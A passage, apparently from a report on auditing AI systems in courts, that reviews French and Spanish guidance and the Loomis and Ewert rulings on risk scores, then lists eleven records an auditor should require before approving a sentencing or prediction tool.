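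*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* surveys other guidance for courts. In joint guidelines from October 2025, France's highest court and lawyers' council ask for human oversight, independent checks of citations and readiness to suspend a tool if its output becomes discriminatory. Spain allows AI to summarize and help with drafting but not to issue final decisions. Most of this guidance is not binding, and courts can easily promise human oversight without testing whether it works.

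Two court rulings on risk scores suggest what judges may demand of prediction tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, provided that the score does not determine the sentence, the judge gives independent reasons, and the report includes a warning about the tool's limits. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken its duty to use accurate information. The service had used risk tools on Indigenous prisoners without taking reasonable steps to check that the tools worked for them, even though developers had tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The Canadian ruling is more useful to an auditor because the court considered whether anyone had tested the tools for the group concerned. A judge who reads a written warning learns that a score may be biased, but not in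 which direction or by how much.

### Records to demand before approval

An auditor can't reconstruct most of this evidence after a system is in use, so the contract should require the developer to supply it beforehand. In its assessment tool, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice advises against using a system to help decide cases if nobody can audit its training data or source code. If a system has not been tested in a trial with judges, that should be an obstacle to using it to recommend sentences, but not to using it only to advise lawyers.

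1. A statement of who will see each prediction, at what stage, and what they may and may not do with it.
2. The source of the training cases, with the number removed at each step and the reason.
3. The date on which each input becomes available, and the results of the leakage checks.
4. What the labels stand for, which of them a higher court later reversed, and how often lawyers who decided a sample without seeing the outcome agreed with the court.
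5. The gaps between groups in the court record, before and after each adjustment, so that the auditor can see whether the model narrows or widens them.
6. The model's results for each group and for combinations of groups, with the number of cases, the margin of error, the share of people whose group is unknown, and the rates of abstentions and failed answers.
7. Counterfactual tests with harmless control edits, including versions that change the district, court and other proxies along with the attribute.
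8. A comparison of judges' decisions with and without the tool, for each group.
9. The exact versions of the model, prompt and case collection behind these results, and a promise to repeat the tests when any of them changes.
10. A log of every prediction shown, the decision that followed and the judge's reasons for departing from the prediction, which auditors and the people affected can obtain.
11. The name of the person who can suspend the system, and the size of the gap between groups at which they must do so.
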